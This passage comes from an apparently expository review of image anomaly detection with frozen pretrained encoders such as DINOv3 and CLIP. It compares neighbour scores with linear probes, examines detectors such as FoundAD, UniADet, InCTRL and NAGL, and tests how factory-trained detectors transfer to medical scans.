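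In one run on RaFD, for example, faces with one expression are normal and faces with any other expression are anomalies. Identity and head angle vary freely but are irrelevant. The researchers repeated each test with three values of the attribute as normal and averaged the AUROCs.

They compared two detectors on the same features and test images. The first was the k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 and only normal images as references. The second was a linear probe trained on labelled normal and anomalous images. The table gives the results for a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet and for DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3 trained on images without labels.

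| Anomalous attribute | ResNet, neighbours | ResNet, probe | DINO, neighbours | DINO, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D: elevation | 79.5% | 88.6% | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Cars3D: azimuth | 89.2% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 97.3% |
| Cars3D: car model | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RaFD: head angle | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| RaFD: identity | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| RaFD: expression | 57.2% | 82.3% | 60.0% | 89.2% |
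| CelebA: hair colour | 56.9% | 84.5% | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| CelebA: hair style | 54.4% | 81.6% | 55.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA: beard style | 57.6% | 91.5% | 60.6% | 94.2% |

The neighbour score is nearly perfect for a new car model or a new person, but little better than guessing for an expression or a beard. On CelebA, DINO averages 58.1% with neighbours and 88.7% with the probe. Two other pretrained models, which the researchers adapted to the normal images, show the same pattern. In all three collections, a model trained from scratch on the normal images did worse on average than the pretrained ones.

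The gap arises because the distance between faces depends mostly on identity and angle and only slightly on expression. A photograph of someone looking angry is therefore close to a photograph of the same person looking happy at the same angle. The features still encode expression, since a linear classifier can predict it from them.

This agrees with the 1/√d theorem but does not test it directly, which would require varying only the number of attributes. DINO used a larger network than the ResNet, and its neighbour scores were as good or slightly better on average, so the table does not show that a more expressive model does worse.

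The probe's AUROC of 84.6% for hair style may mean that the features lack some information about hair style, as the researchers suggest, or that the labels are imperfect. The researchers built this attribute by merging existing labels such as "straight hair" and "receding hairline", which can both be true of one person.

### What guidance adds

In a further test, one value of an attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal. The researchers included a guided detector, which had learned to classify the normal images by the relevant attribute, such as expression, but had seen no anomalies. For expression, its neighbour score was 70.8%, against 54.7% for the unguided ResNet. For elevation, the scores were 69.1% and 58.5%. On CelebA, the average rose only from 54.2% to 61.9% with guidance.

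Guidance towards the wrong attribute can be worse than none. For new identities in RaFD, the neighbour score was 99.9% after training on identity, 97.5% without guidance and 72.8% after training on head angle. For new car models, it was 96.8% after training on car model, 87.9% without guidance and 67.1% after training on azimuth. This would be expected if training on an attribute makes it dominate the distance and shrinks the others.

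### What a linear probe can establish

A high probe score means that a weighted sum of the features can recover the information, but not that the same weighted sum works for every task. Each figure in the probe columns averages several probes, each with its own labelled anomalies.

The design rules out a fixed abnormality direction because a happy face is normal in one run and anomalous in another. Suppose a detector gives each photograph the same score whatever the references are. The chance that an angry face scores higher than a happy one and the chance of the reverse add up to 100%, and the same holds for any other pair of expressions. If each expression takes a turn as the normal one and all are equally common, the detector's AUROC therefore averages exactly 50%. Only a detector that gets some information about the current task, such as normal references or labels, can do better. Gao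 and Wang's fixed pair of vectors can succeed on factory damage because scratches are rarely normal.

The features can also support better performance than a probe achieves. If the relevant attribute correlates with an irrelevant one in the training data, the probe may learn the irrelevant one.

### Repeating the test with newer encoders

The models in that experiment date from before 2023. Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025) ran the closest repeat with newer models in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*. They used CLIP, took blond people without glasses in CelebA as the references, and tested separately for anomalous hair colour and for glasses.

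For hair colour, the neighbour score had an AUROC of 83.3% and the linear probe 98.2%. For glasses the figures were 83.0% and 99.7%. The gap is smaller than in the earlier experiment, but the two are hard to compare because blond hair was always the normal value here. The AUPR for glasses shows the practical difference better: 21.6% with neighbours and 98.4% with the probe. Glasses appear in about 6% of the test images. (The paper's description of the test set has the shares with and without glasses the wrong way round, since an AUPR of 21.6% would make no sense if most images were anomalies.)

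More reference images did little to close the gap. When Yun and colleagues added normal images that varied in the irrelevant attribute, such as blond people with glasses for the hair-colour test, the AUROC rose by 0.1 points for hair colour and 2.3 points for glasses.

Naming the attribute helped far more. Yun and colleagues wrote descriptions such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" for many hair colours and computed the differences between the descriptions' CLIP text features. The main directions of these differences form a small set of axes for hair colour. The method projects each image's features onto these axes and then applies the ordinary neighbour score. It reached an AUROC of 95.0% for hair colour and 98.1% for glasses, without any labelled anomalies.

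The number of axes affects performance much as the toy model predicts. For glasses, the AUROC was 65.9% with two axes, 98.1% with six and 89.7% with 64, compared with 83.0% for the full features. Too few axes miss the attribute, and too many reintroduce irrelevant ones. The headline results use the best number of axes, which a user without labelled anomalies would have to guess.

On photographs of water birds and land birds, naming the attribute even beat the probe, by 95.6% to 91.0%. Water birds nearly always appear in front of water in the training data, so the probe probably relied partly on the background, which was balanced in the test data.

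Yun and colleagues also tried larger and different encoders. For glasses, the neighbour score fell from 83.0% to 81.0% and then 75.0% across three increasing sizes of CLIP, while the score with named attributes stayed at about 98%. The larger models evidently still encoded the information, but plain distance captured it less well. For hair colour, however, the neighbour score barely changed with size, and on the birds it was higher for the two larger models than for the smallest.

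All the encoders in this comparison learned from images paired with text, and all predate DINOv3. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole neighbour-versus-probe experiment on DINOv3.

### Distance as a measure of damage

Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from frozen features in *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (ICLR 2026). They pasted artificial defects of growing size onto a normal photograph and measured how far the features moved from those of the original. The distance grew with the area of the defect for both DINOv2 and SigLIP, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP.

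Their explanation is that pretraining on huge numbers of photographs teaches an encoder the "natural image manifold", the region of feature space that ordinary images occupy, and that anomalies move an image away from this region, with larger anomalies moving it further.

The measurement compares an altered image with its own original, so it shows only that the distance tracks how much of the image has changed. A larger pasted area alters more patches, and almost any encoder that responds to local detail would register that. Showing that the distance tracks abnormality would also require testing harmless changes of the same size, such as a different background or a rotated object, and finding that the distance stays small.

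Zhai and colleagues built a detector called FoundAD on this observation. It keeps the encoder frozen and trains a small network, the projector φ, to undo damage in feature space:

1. Take a normal image and, half of the time, paste an artificial defect onto it.
2. Compute the features f_s of the resulting image and f_r of the original.
3. Train φ so that φ(f_s) is as close as possible to f_r.

For a new image with features f, the anomaly score of each patch is ‖φ(f) − f‖², the squared size of the projector's correction. A normal patch should need almost no correction. The image's score is the average over its highest-scoring patches, ten for MVTec-AD and six for VisA.

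A single projector covers all the products in a collection and can be trained on as little as one normal image of each. With DINOv3, its AUROC was 96.1% on MVTec-AD and 92.6% on VisA with one image per product, and 97.1% and 94.4% with four. PatchCore with one image per product reached only 63.7% on MVTec-AD when all products shared one memory, compared with 83.4% when each had its own. In a shared memory, a defect in one product can match a normal patch of another.

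FoundAD's projector must be trained on normal images of the products it will inspect, so the features transfer but engineers still have to build a new model of normality. The artificial defects also supply a prior, because the projector learns from them to remove pasted-in irregularities.

The choice of encoder mattered more than the projector. Zhai and colleagues ran the same method on seven encoders, with one normal image per product from MVTec-AD:

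| Encoder | Pretraining | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images only | 96.1% |
| DINOv2 | images only | 95.2% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP combined | images, and images with text | 92.5% |
| DINO | images only | 88.3% |
| SigLIP | images with text | 87.8% |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.0% |
| WideResNet | labelled images | 73.1% |

PatchCore also uses a WideResNet, so the projector accounts for roughly 10 points over PatchCore's shared memory, and the change to DINOv3 accounts for another 23. CLIP scored low partly because it received images 224 pixels wide, which gives 196 patches, while DINOv3 received images 512 pixels wide, which gives 1,024. Resolution cannot explain the whole ranking, because SigLIP also received 512-pixel images and still scored 8 points below DINOv3.

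*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* found a similar trend with a different detector. Across encoders, anomaly detection performance correlated strongly (R² = 0.91) with ImageNet linear-probe accuracy. General improvements in vision models thus seem to carry over to factory defects, although the gains may be leveling off. Both *SubspaceAD* and *Flownomaly* found that the largest DINOv3, with seven billion parameters, did no better than the largest DINOv2 when given only a few normal images.

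As with hair colour and facial expression, FoundAD's failures occur because the features also change with things that don't affect whether a part is sound. It missed a defect on a screw that lay at a different angle from the screws in training, and another on a candle in an overexposed photograph. It also raised a false alarm over stains on the platform under a circuit board.

Adding rotated and flipped copies of the normal images is a simple remedy for screws. In *DuoAD* (2026), which works with frozen encoders and a few normal images, it raised AUROC on screws with DINOv3 from 56.8% to 90.0%. The same copies lowered AUROC by about one point each on capsules and transistors. A variant that chooses which copies to add for each product kept the gain on screws and avoided both losses. However, it can only correct for rotation and flipping, because its designers chose those two in advance as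 changes that might not matter.

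## Training on factory defects and testing on medical images

All the detectors in the previous section needed normal images of whatever they were inspecting. A pattern of abnormality that stayed the same across domains would make those images unnecessary. To look for one, researchers train a detector on photographs of damaged products and then run it, unchanged, on medical images. If the detector finds tumours, it must be using something that tumours share with factory defects, or something that its foundation model learned before the training on defects.

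### From words to two vectors

This line of work began in 2023 with WinCLIP, which uses CLIP to compare an image with descriptions of an intact object and a damaged one. Figueira, D'Amicantonio and Bondarau (2026), in *RADIOlogy*, reuse its descriptions. They combine 22 templates, such as "a photo of a bottle", with phrases for the object's state, such as "flawless bottle" or "bottle with defect". CLIP's text model turns each description into a vector. Averaging the vectors gives t_n for a normal bottle and t_a for a damaged one. For an image with features z, the difference between the two similarities is

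⟨z, t_a⟩ − ⟨z, t_n⟩ = ⟨z, t_a − t_n⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which equals the cosine when all vectors have length one. The word "bottle" contributes to both descriptions, so the subtraction removes most of it and leaves an axis that runs from intact to damaged. This is an abnormality direction made entirely from words, without any training on defects.

The similarities differ very little. If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the damaged bottle and 0.25 with the normal one, the scoring formula from the opening section, with T = 0.01, gives a score of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A gap of 0.02 is therefore enough for a confident prediction.

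Finding the defect within the image is harder because it requires a score for every patch. Figueira and colleagues tested plain CLIP on MVTec-AD and got an AUROC of 88.2% for whole images but 34.7% for pixels, which is worse than guessing. CLIP's training matches only the summary vector with captions, and that vector mixes with the patches throughout the network, so the patches are only loosely connected to words. WinCLIP avoids the problem by covering the image with windows of several sizes and running CLIP on each, which is slow. In newer models such as SigLIP, a small module at the end builds the summary directly from the patch vectors, which ties them more closely to captions. With SigLIP, the same patch scoring reached a pixel AUROC of 84.2%.

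AnomalyCLIP (2024) replaced the written descriptions with learned ones. According to *MoECLIP* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the method gives the text model trainable vectors in place of ordinary words and adjusts them on labelled defects. The learned prompts do not name the object, so the same t_n and t_a apply to every product and, in principle, to a brain scan.

After this training, the text model always receives the same input and returns the same two vectors. Gao and Wang concluded that a detector could learn the two vectors directly, without the text model. Their detector, UniADet, uses the fixed pair n and a given earlier as the first example of a fixed pattern. On CLIP features, its mean image AUROC over six industrial collections was 91.6%, compared with 87.2% for AnomalyCLIP. Because it has no text model, it can also use encoders that never learned from captions, such as DINOv3.

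### Ten directions instead of one

UniADet takes features from five of an encoder's 24 layers (12, 15, 18, 21 and 24). At each layer, it applies the same scoring formula twice, using one pair of vectors for the summary vector and another for the patches. The final image score gives equal weight to the whole-image score and the highest value on the patch map, so a small defect can raise it even when the summary vector barely changes.

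Gao and Wang separated the pairs because the boundary between normal and anomalous differs between summary vectors and patch vectors. With CLIP and a single pair for everything, image AUROC was 85.4% on MVTec-AD and 77.9% on VisA. Separate pairs for images and patches raised these figures to 91.8% and 85.9%. Adding separate pairs for each layer raised them only to 92.2% and 86.0%, although it helped somewhat more in locating defects. "Abnormal" therefore has no single direction even within one network, and UniADet uses ten fixed directions.

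The number of learned parameters that Gao and Wang report, 0.002 million with DINOv3, doesn't fit this design. The DINOv3 version they use has features of 1,024 numbers, the same length that Aqeel, Nazir and colleagues (2026) give for their own DINOv3 detector in *Anomaly-Aware Vision-Language Adapters for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection*. One pair of vectors therefore has 2,048 numbers, which matches the reported figure, but five layers and two tasks require ten pairs, or 20,480 numbers (about 0.02 million). The figure for CLIP, 0.0015 million, also matches a single pair, with 768 numbers in each vector. Gao and Wang say that UniADet has 10,000 times fewer learned parameters than Bayes-PFL, an earlier detector with 27 million. The correct ratio is between 1,000 and 2,000.

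Even the corrected count is so small that UniADet can memorise very little about the products during training. Nearly everything it can recognise must therefore already be in the frozen features, and the factory images only help to pick out the useful directions.

Results from larger detectors support this reading. Aqeel and colleagues also start from frozen DINOv3 features but train 28 million parameters, split between a module for normal images and one for anomalous images. CLIP's text model determines how much each module contributes. Their detector's pixel AUROC on three colon polyp datasets was 90.6%, 82.9% and 90.7%, compared with 91.7%, 86.7% and 91.5% for UniADet with DINOv3. Park and colleagues' MoECLIP passes each patch feature from a frozen CLIP through two of four small trained modules, chosen according to the patch's content. It performed best on MVTec-AD when the modules' output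 had a weight of 0.1 and the original features 0.9, and performance dropped sharply when the modules' weight rose above 0.4.

### Results on eight medical collections

Gao and Wang trained UniADet on the test portion of VisA, which has 962 normal and 1,200 defective images. They tested the model from the end of training, without selecting the best checkpoint, on eight medical collections. The table gives the image AUROC for the brain scans, and the pixel AUROC followed by the pixel AUPR for the other five collections.

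| Collection | Content | WinCLIP | UniADet, CLIP | UniADet, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadCT | head CT scans | 83.7% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| BrainMRI | brain MRI scans | 92.0% | 95.7% | 91.9% |
| Br35H | brain MRI scans | 80.5% | 97.4% | 92.3% |
| *Mean, brain scans* | | *85.4%* | *96.7%* | *93.3%* |
| ISIC | skin lesions | 83.3% / 62.4% | 92.6% / 84.2% | 95.9% / 90.6% |
| ColonDB | colon polyps | 64.8% / 14.3% | 84.0% / 36.2% | 86.7% / 33.3% |
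| ClinicDB | colon polyps | 70.7% / 19.4% | 90.1% / 55.8% | 91.5% / 57.5% |
| Endo | colon polyps | 68.2% / 23.8% | 90.7% / 62.5% | 92.8% / 68.5% |
| Kvasir | colon polyps | 69.8% / 27.5% | 87.5% / 57.5% | 91.7% / 65.9% |
| *Mean, lesions* | | *71.4% / 29.5%* | *89.0% / 59.2%* | *91.7% / 63.2%* |

These are good results for a detector that learned about anomalies from circuit boards, capsules and candles. The DINOv3 version is stronger evidence of transfer because DINOv3 learned from images alone. Medical captions cannot have taught it what counts as anomalous, so the vectors that pick out polyps and moles must come from the factory defects.

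But the factory training doesn't account for the whole gap to WinCLIP. Park and colleagues note that the standard WinCLIP results come from a smaller CLIP model and images 240 pixels wide. UniADet used images more than twice as wide, and polyps and moles are easier to outline at higher resolution.

DINOv3 did better than CLIP at outlining lesions but worse at classifying whole scans as normal or abnormal. It scored 91.9% on BrainMRI, no better than WinCLIP, which scored 92.0% without any training on anomalies. CLIP may have an advantage with brain scans because some of the captions it learned from described tumours, but no experiment has tested this.

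The contents of the eight collections also limit what the scores can show. According to Gao and Wang's statistics, the five lesion collections contain no healthy images, so the pixel scores measure only how well a detector separates a lesion from its surroundings in an image known to contain one. A detector that also marked a "lesion" in every healthy colon would get the same score. The three brain collections do include healthy scans, but they have no outlines of the diseased area, and HeadCT has only 200 images. None of the eight can therefore be used to test both whether a detector recognises disease and whether it bases that judgement on the diseased area.

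Factory collections can be harder for these detectors than medical ones. UniADet's image AUROC on Real-IAD was 78.6% with CLIP and 81.2% with DINOv3. Aqeel and colleagues, who also trained on VisA, got 59.4% on MVTec-AD2, a newer set of industrial products, which was the best result of the five methods they compared. Even detectors trained on factory defects seem to find tumours on scans more easily than many factory defects. Skin lesions, polyps and tumours in the medical collections are mostly compact patches that differ in colour, brightness or texture from their surroundings, as stains and chips on products do. The evidence therefore supports a fixed pattern for visible local irregularity, which is narrower than abnormality in general.

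Newer factory-trained detectors haven't changed the results much. *SCRA-CLIP* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single normal and anomalous vectors with 16 typical patch directions for each state at each layer. The detector uses these directions and the test image's features to build a new pair of text vectors for each image, so it no longer has one fixed direction. Trained on VisA, it reached an image AUROC of 98.3% on HeadCT, 96.8% on BrainMRI and 98.4% on Br35H, all slightly above UniADet's results. Its pixel AUROC was 93.2% on ISIC, 90.5% on ClinicDB and 87.8% on Kvasir, all below UniADet with DINOv3. The paper compares the detector with twelve others, but not with UniADet.

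### How much the factory images contribute

Comparison with a detector not trained on defects would show how much of this success comes from training on factory images. Figueira and colleagues built one, RADIOlogy, around C-RADIOv4, an encoder trained to reproduce the features of SigLIP2, DINOv3 and SAM3, which outlines objects. RADIOlogy scores a whole image with the difference ⟨z, t_a − t_n⟩ from above, using only text vectors. The table compares it with other detectors on the same three collections of brain scans.

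| Detector | Factory training | Mean image AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | no | 85.4% |
| Plain CLIP with RADIOlogy's scoring | no | 91.9% |
| RADIOlogy, factory words | no | 92.3% |
| RADIOlogy, clinical words | no | 97.3% |
| UniADet, DINOv3 | yes | 93.3% |
| UniADet, CLIP | yes | 96.7% |
| SCRA-CLIP | yes | 97.8% |

The best untrained detector was only half a point behind the best trained one, and even plain CLIP was close to UniADet with DINOv3. The choice of descriptions and scoring matters a great deal, since Chen and colleagues list an average of only 69.6% for plain CLIP on the same three collections. Comparing a trained detector with this weaker baseline makes factory training appear to add nearly 30 points.

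RADIOlogy also did well at outlining lesions. Its pixel AUROC was 89.6% on ClinicDB and 89.5% on ColonDB, compared with 91.5% and 86.7% for UniADet with DINOv3. Factory training had a clearer advantage on ISIC's skin lesions, with 95.9% against 90.5%. Comparisons between papers are rough, since WinCLIP's pixel AUROC on ClinicDB is 70.7% in Gao and Wang's table but 51.2% in the tables of Aqeel et al. and Chen et al.

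In a model trained on captions, researchers can thus use words instead of labelled defects to find a useful direction. This weakens the claim that a detector learns about disease from factory defects, but it supports the more general idea that pretrained features contain directions shared by many kinds of visible damage and disease.

The same experiments also show where a single direction falls short. Figueira and colleagues compared factory words such as "damaged" and "with flaw" with clinical ones such as "with a lesion", "with a tumor" and "diseased", keeping everything else the same. They tested their own method, WinCLIP, and SAA+, an earlier method that uses words mainly to propose regions that might be defective. The table shows image-level AUROC averaged over three brain datasets and pixel-level AUROC averaged over four lesion datasets.

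| Method | Measure | Factory words | Clinical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | image | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| WinCLIP | pixel | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| SAA+ | image | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| SAA+ | pixel | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| RADIOlogy | image | 92.3% | 97.3% |
| RADIOlogy | pixel | 81.1% | 87.3% |

WinCLIP and SAA+ performed about as well overall with factory words as with clinical words, and WinCLIP recognised diseased scans better with factory words. Figueira and colleagues suspect that WinCLIP's scoring is overfitted to its industrial vocabulary, though the result could also mean that "damaged" already covers disease. The SAA+ result is weak evidence for either explanation, because words only slightly influence its scores and its image AUROC is close to chance with both vocabularies.

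In RADIOlogy, where words determine the score directly, clinical words were clearly better than factory words, but the gain varied greatly between collections. Pixel AUROC for skin lesions was 90.2% with factory words and 90.5% with clinical ones, while for thyroid nodules in ultrasound images it rose from 64.0% to 79.5%. The word "damaged" works for moles because they look enough like stains, but it apparently doesn't work as well for nodules in grainy ultrasound images. The factory direction therefore works for some medical images, but finding a better one for the rest requires someone to specify that the images are medical. The clinical words also come close to revealing the answer, since they include "tumor" and two of the three brain collections consist of scans with and without tumours.

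### Training on brain scans instead

If industrial and medical anomalies were the same to a detector, training on medical rather than industrial images would not improve its results on other medical images. Park and colleagues tested this by training MoECLIP once on VisA and once on a collection of brain MRI scans with outlined lesions, then testing both versions on eight other medical collections. The table gives the results for each collection because averages hide the pattern.

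| Collection | Image AUROC, factory | Image AUROC, brain | Pixel AUPR, factory | Pixel AUPR, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 96.6% | 98.8% | – | – |
| Liver CT | 74.0% | 77.2% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| Retinal OCT | 85.5% | 85.7% | 66.3% | 60.1% |
| ColonDB | – | – | 34.8% | 52.1% |
| ClinicDB | – | – | 49.9% | 57.9% |
| CVC-300 | – | – | 53.0% | 73.0% |
| Endo | – | – | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Kvasir | – | – | 57.6% | 62.7% |
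| *Mean* | *85.4%* | *87.2%* | *47.8%* | *54.5%* |

Training on brain scans raised the image AUROC by 1.8 points on average, and most of that gain came from head CT and liver CT. It raised the pixel AUPR by 6.7 points but the pixel AUROC by only 0.6, which is common when lesions cover a small part of most images.

The whole gain in AUPR came from polyp images. After training on brain scans, AUPR was slightly lower on liver scans and six points lower on retinal scans. The largest gain, 20 points, was on CVC-300, which has only 60 images but counts as much in the mean as Kvasir, which has 1,000 images and where AUPR rose five points.

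Park and colleagues conclude that training data from the same domain improves detection, but brain scans and colonoscopy images have little in common. A brain scan is a greyscale slice through the head, while a colonoscopy image is a colour video frame of moist tissue. The experiment therefore compares two transfers between domains and doesn't measure how well a detector could do with labelled examples from the target domain. Polyps and brain tumours are both rounded masses, whereas many factory defects are thin scratches or small chips. The similar shape of polyps and tumours could explain why training on brain scans helped with polyps and not with retinas, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

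The brain scans are probably also at a disadvantage because they cover a single organ, while VisA contains twelve products and many types of defect. A more varied collection of medical images might have led to a larger gain. The 1.8 points are therefore weak evidence that factory images are almost as good a training source as medical images, and stronger evidence that a detector can learn some of what it needs from either.

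### Scans in which the lesion is less obvious

The datasets HeadCT, BrainMRI and Br35H appear in nearly every paper on this subject, and most detectors now score above 90% on them. BMAD, a benchmark for medical anomaly detection, is harder. Park and colleagues used three of its collections, each with several hundred healthy and several hundred diseased scans. OCT (optical coherence tomography) produces cross-sections of the retina. All the detectors in the table except WinCLIP were trained on VisA. The first three columns of figures give the image AUROC.

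| BMAD collection | WinCLIP | AnomalyCLIP | MoECLIP | MoECLIP, pixel AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 45.1% | 70.8% | 88.5% | 61.3% |
| Retinal OCT | 53.7% | 74.7% | 85.5% | 66.3% |
| Liver CT | 66.5% | 68.2% | 74.0% | 10.8% |

MoECLIP had the highest image AUROC of the seven methods compared on all three collections. The brain scans are especially useful because the other results also include brain MRI. In Gao and Wang's comparison, WinCLIP got 92.0% and AnomalyCLIP 90.2% on BrainMRI. On BMAD's brain scans, the same methods got 45.1% and 70.8%. The organ and the type of scanner are the same, so much of the apparent transfer to brain MRI must depend on the particular collection. In small collections, healthy and diseased scans may differ in ways unrelated to the tumour, such as the scanner settings or the height of the slice through the head. A detector could then score well without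 finding the tumour. BrainMRI and Br35H don't include tumour outlines, so this can't be checked.

The weakest result is on liver CT, with an AUROC of 74%. If the scores of healthy and diseased scans followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would find about 35% of the diseased scans at a false-positive rate of 10%. The pixel AUROC on the same scans was 97.2%, but almost any detector gets a high pixel AUROC because most pixels in a liver scan are easy to recognise as healthy. WinCLIP reached 97.1% with no training. The AUPR was only 10.8%, so most of the pixels the detector marks as diseased are healthy.

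BMAD also includes chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue, which Gao and Wang, Park and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Aqeel and colleagues, and Figueira and colleagues all left out. These images would be a demanding test of the idea that a detector trained on factory defects recognises local irregularity. Even healthy tissue is a crowded pattern of irregular cells under a microscope, and pneumonia can appear on an X-ray as a haze over much of a lung, without a clear edge.

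### Anomalies with no damaged spot

Some anomalies, such as Gao and Wang's example of a missing battery cell, have no irregular patch. A milder form of the problem appears in their MVTec-AD results, where some of the faulty transistors are misplaced or missing. The pixel AUROC for transistors was 71.3% with CLIP and 69.1% with DINOv2, the lowest among the 15 products for each encoder. For leather, where any cut or stain stands out against an even surface, it was 99.4% with both.

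Giving UniADet a single normal image for reference raised its mean image AUROC over six industrial collections from 91.7% to 95.6% with DINOv3. Gao and Wang did not try this on the medical collections, explaining that these lack normal reference images and that organs, unlike manufactured parts, don't keep a rigid shape. Two healthy colons can look more different from each other than a healthy colon and one with a small polyp.

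Many medical anomalies are relative in this way. An X-ray of an enlarged heart may show no lesion, and each patch of the image could come from a healthy person. Only the heart's size relative to the chest is abnormal, and a direction in feature space that marks damaged patches will not detect that.

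## Training a model to compare with normal examples

Detecting relative anomalies, such as an enlarged heart, requires comparison with normal examples from the new domain, and only the way of comparing has to transfer. Researchers train a model to compare by repeatedly giving it one image to judge and a few normal images of the same product, all from a labelled collection, usually of factory photographs. They then run the model unchanged on other collections, supplying normal images from each.

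### Subtracting the closest normal match

Most of these detectors use residual features, which are the differences between a patch's features and those of its closest match among the normal references. According to *ResAD* (2024), the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the product. Residuals should then be near zero for normal patches, even on a new product, and larger for defects.

Suppose a model describes each patch with three numbers, and a factory has one normal reference patch for metal nuts and one for wood.

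| Patch | Features | Normal reference | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact nut | (8, 1, 3) | (8, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |
| Scratched nut | (8, 2, 6) | (8, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 4) | 4.1 |
| Intact wood | (1, 8, 3) | (1, 7, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Scratched wood | (2, 7, 7) | (1, 7, 3) | (1, 0, 4) | 4.1 |

In the original features, the scratched nut is 7.9 away from the scratched wood but only 4.1 from the normal nut, because the material affects the features more than the scratch does. The residuals of the two scratches are 1.4 apart. A detector trained on nuts to raise an alarm when the third number of the residual is large would also find the scratch on the wood.

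*ResAD++* (2025) gives evidence that the subtraction helps. Two older detectors, UniAD and SimpleNet, did poorly on products absent from their training data, and switching them to residual features improved their results on MVTec-AD by 16 to 26 points. The idea also works outside images. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses distances to normal neighbours as the transferable signal, and *DR-GGAD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies residuals to graphs.

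However, the size of a residual is not always a good guide to abnormality. Xiao points out in *Hunting Normality from Query Sample via Residual Learning for Generalist Anomaly Detection* that a subtle defect can leave a small residual, while an unusual but defect-free item can leave a large one if normal items vary a lot.

### InCTRL

Zhu and Pang (2024), in *Toward Generalist Anomaly Detection via In-context Residual Learning with Few-shot Sample Prompts*, introduced one of the first detectors of this kind, InCTRL. It uses a frozen CLIP model with a few small trained layers and combines three signals:

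- For each patch, it computes one minus the cosine similarity to the closest reference patch, averaged over several layers of the network.
- For the whole image, it subtracts the average summary vector of the references from the image's own summary vector. A small classifier turns the difference into a score.
- It compares the image with written descriptions of normal and damaged objects, as WinCLIP does.

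Zhu and Pang trained InCTRL on MVTec-AD and tested it on eight other datasets. The table gives the AUROC on some of them. The first column of scores is for a version of WinCLIP that uses only the descriptions. In the other columns, WinCLIP and InCTRL also used two normal images.

| Test collection | Descriptions only | WinCLIP | InCTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells (ELPV) | 73.3% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
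| Brain MRI | 92.6% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one class normal | 92.4% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten digits, one digit normal | 67.8% | 81.0% | 89.2% |
| Handwritten digits, even digits normal | 62.0% | 63.2% | 63.5% |

The result for single digits is the clearest evidence that the comparison transfers. As with the facial expressions, each digit is normal in one test and anomalous in the others, so a fixed pattern of abnormality would not help. The patch distances alone gave an AUROC of 89.0%. When Zhu and Pang concatenated the two sets of features instead of subtracting them, AUROC fell to 81.9%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the descriptions accounted for nearly all of the performance.

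When the even digits were the normal class, two references couldn't show all five kinds of normal digit, and InCTRL was barely better than the descriptions alone. Its results improved as the references covered more of the normal classes. Limited references also caused one of its false alarms on solar cells, where the sound cell's texture differed from that of both references. *InCTRLv2* (Zhu, Niu and Pang, 2026) extends the approach from whole images to outlining the anomalous region.

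### How much a normal image adds

A few normal images can improve results considerably without training the model to compare. Gao and Wang add a patch memory like PatchCore's to UniADet and average the memory's anomaly map with the one from UniADet's fixed abnormality directions. The table shows the image AUROC with DINOv2 features, alongside that of Dinomaly, which trains on the full set of normal images.

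| Normal images per product | MVTec-AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 91.3% | 82.5% |
| One | 97.6% | 95.2% | 88.7% |
| Two | 98.0% | 96.1% | 89.0% |
| Four | 98.7% | 96.9% | 90.3% |
| Full set (Dinomaly) | 99.6% | 98.7% | 89.3% |

The first normal image accounts for most of the gain. On Real-IAD it adds 6.2 points, and three more images add only another 1.6. Normal images also help locate defects. With DINOv3 features, one normal image raised the average pixel AUPR across six industrial datasets from 47.4% to 60.1%.

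Gao and Wang present the Real-IAD result as the first time a few-shot detector has beaten the best full-shot one. However, in Chae and colleagues' comparison, Dinomaly and ProCon both did better on Real-IAD than the few-shot detector. This is probably because that comparison used a separate model for each product, whereas the Dinomaly figure above comes from one model for all products. A full set of normal images therefore still has an advantage when each product can have its own detector.

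The untrained comparison also did better than MetaUAS, which learned its comparison from scratch on synthetic pairs and reached 90.7% on MVTec-AD and 81.2% on VisA with one normal image. The encoders differ, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone, but it suggests that good features matter more than a learned rule for comparing them.

### Adding an example of the defect

Factories often have a few defective parts, and hospitals have diagnosed cases, which can show what kinds of departure from normal matter. *Normal-Abnormal Guided Generalist Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces NAGL, a detector that also uses one defective image from the new domain, with the damaged area outlined.

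The obvious way to use such an image is to flag any patch that resembles the damaged area. Wang and colleagues found that this made results worse:

| Method | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from one normal image | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| Similarity to one defective image | 70.1% | 58.8% |
| Both combined | 90.7% | 77.2% |
| NAGL, with both images | 95.8% | 88.5% |

A scratched patch of a nut still looks mostly like a nut, so intact patches resemble it too. NAGL avoids this by working with residuals:

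1. It subtracts from each patch in the damaged area its closest normal match. A trained attention layer, which computes weighted averages, condenses these residuals into 25 vectors that describe how the defect differs from normal.
2. It computes residuals for the new image in the same way and looks for patches whose residuals resemble those 25 vectors. It averages the original features of these patches into a new set of vectors, which describe what the defect looks like in this particular image.
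3. It scores each patch by its similarity to the new vectors plus its distance from the closest normal patch.

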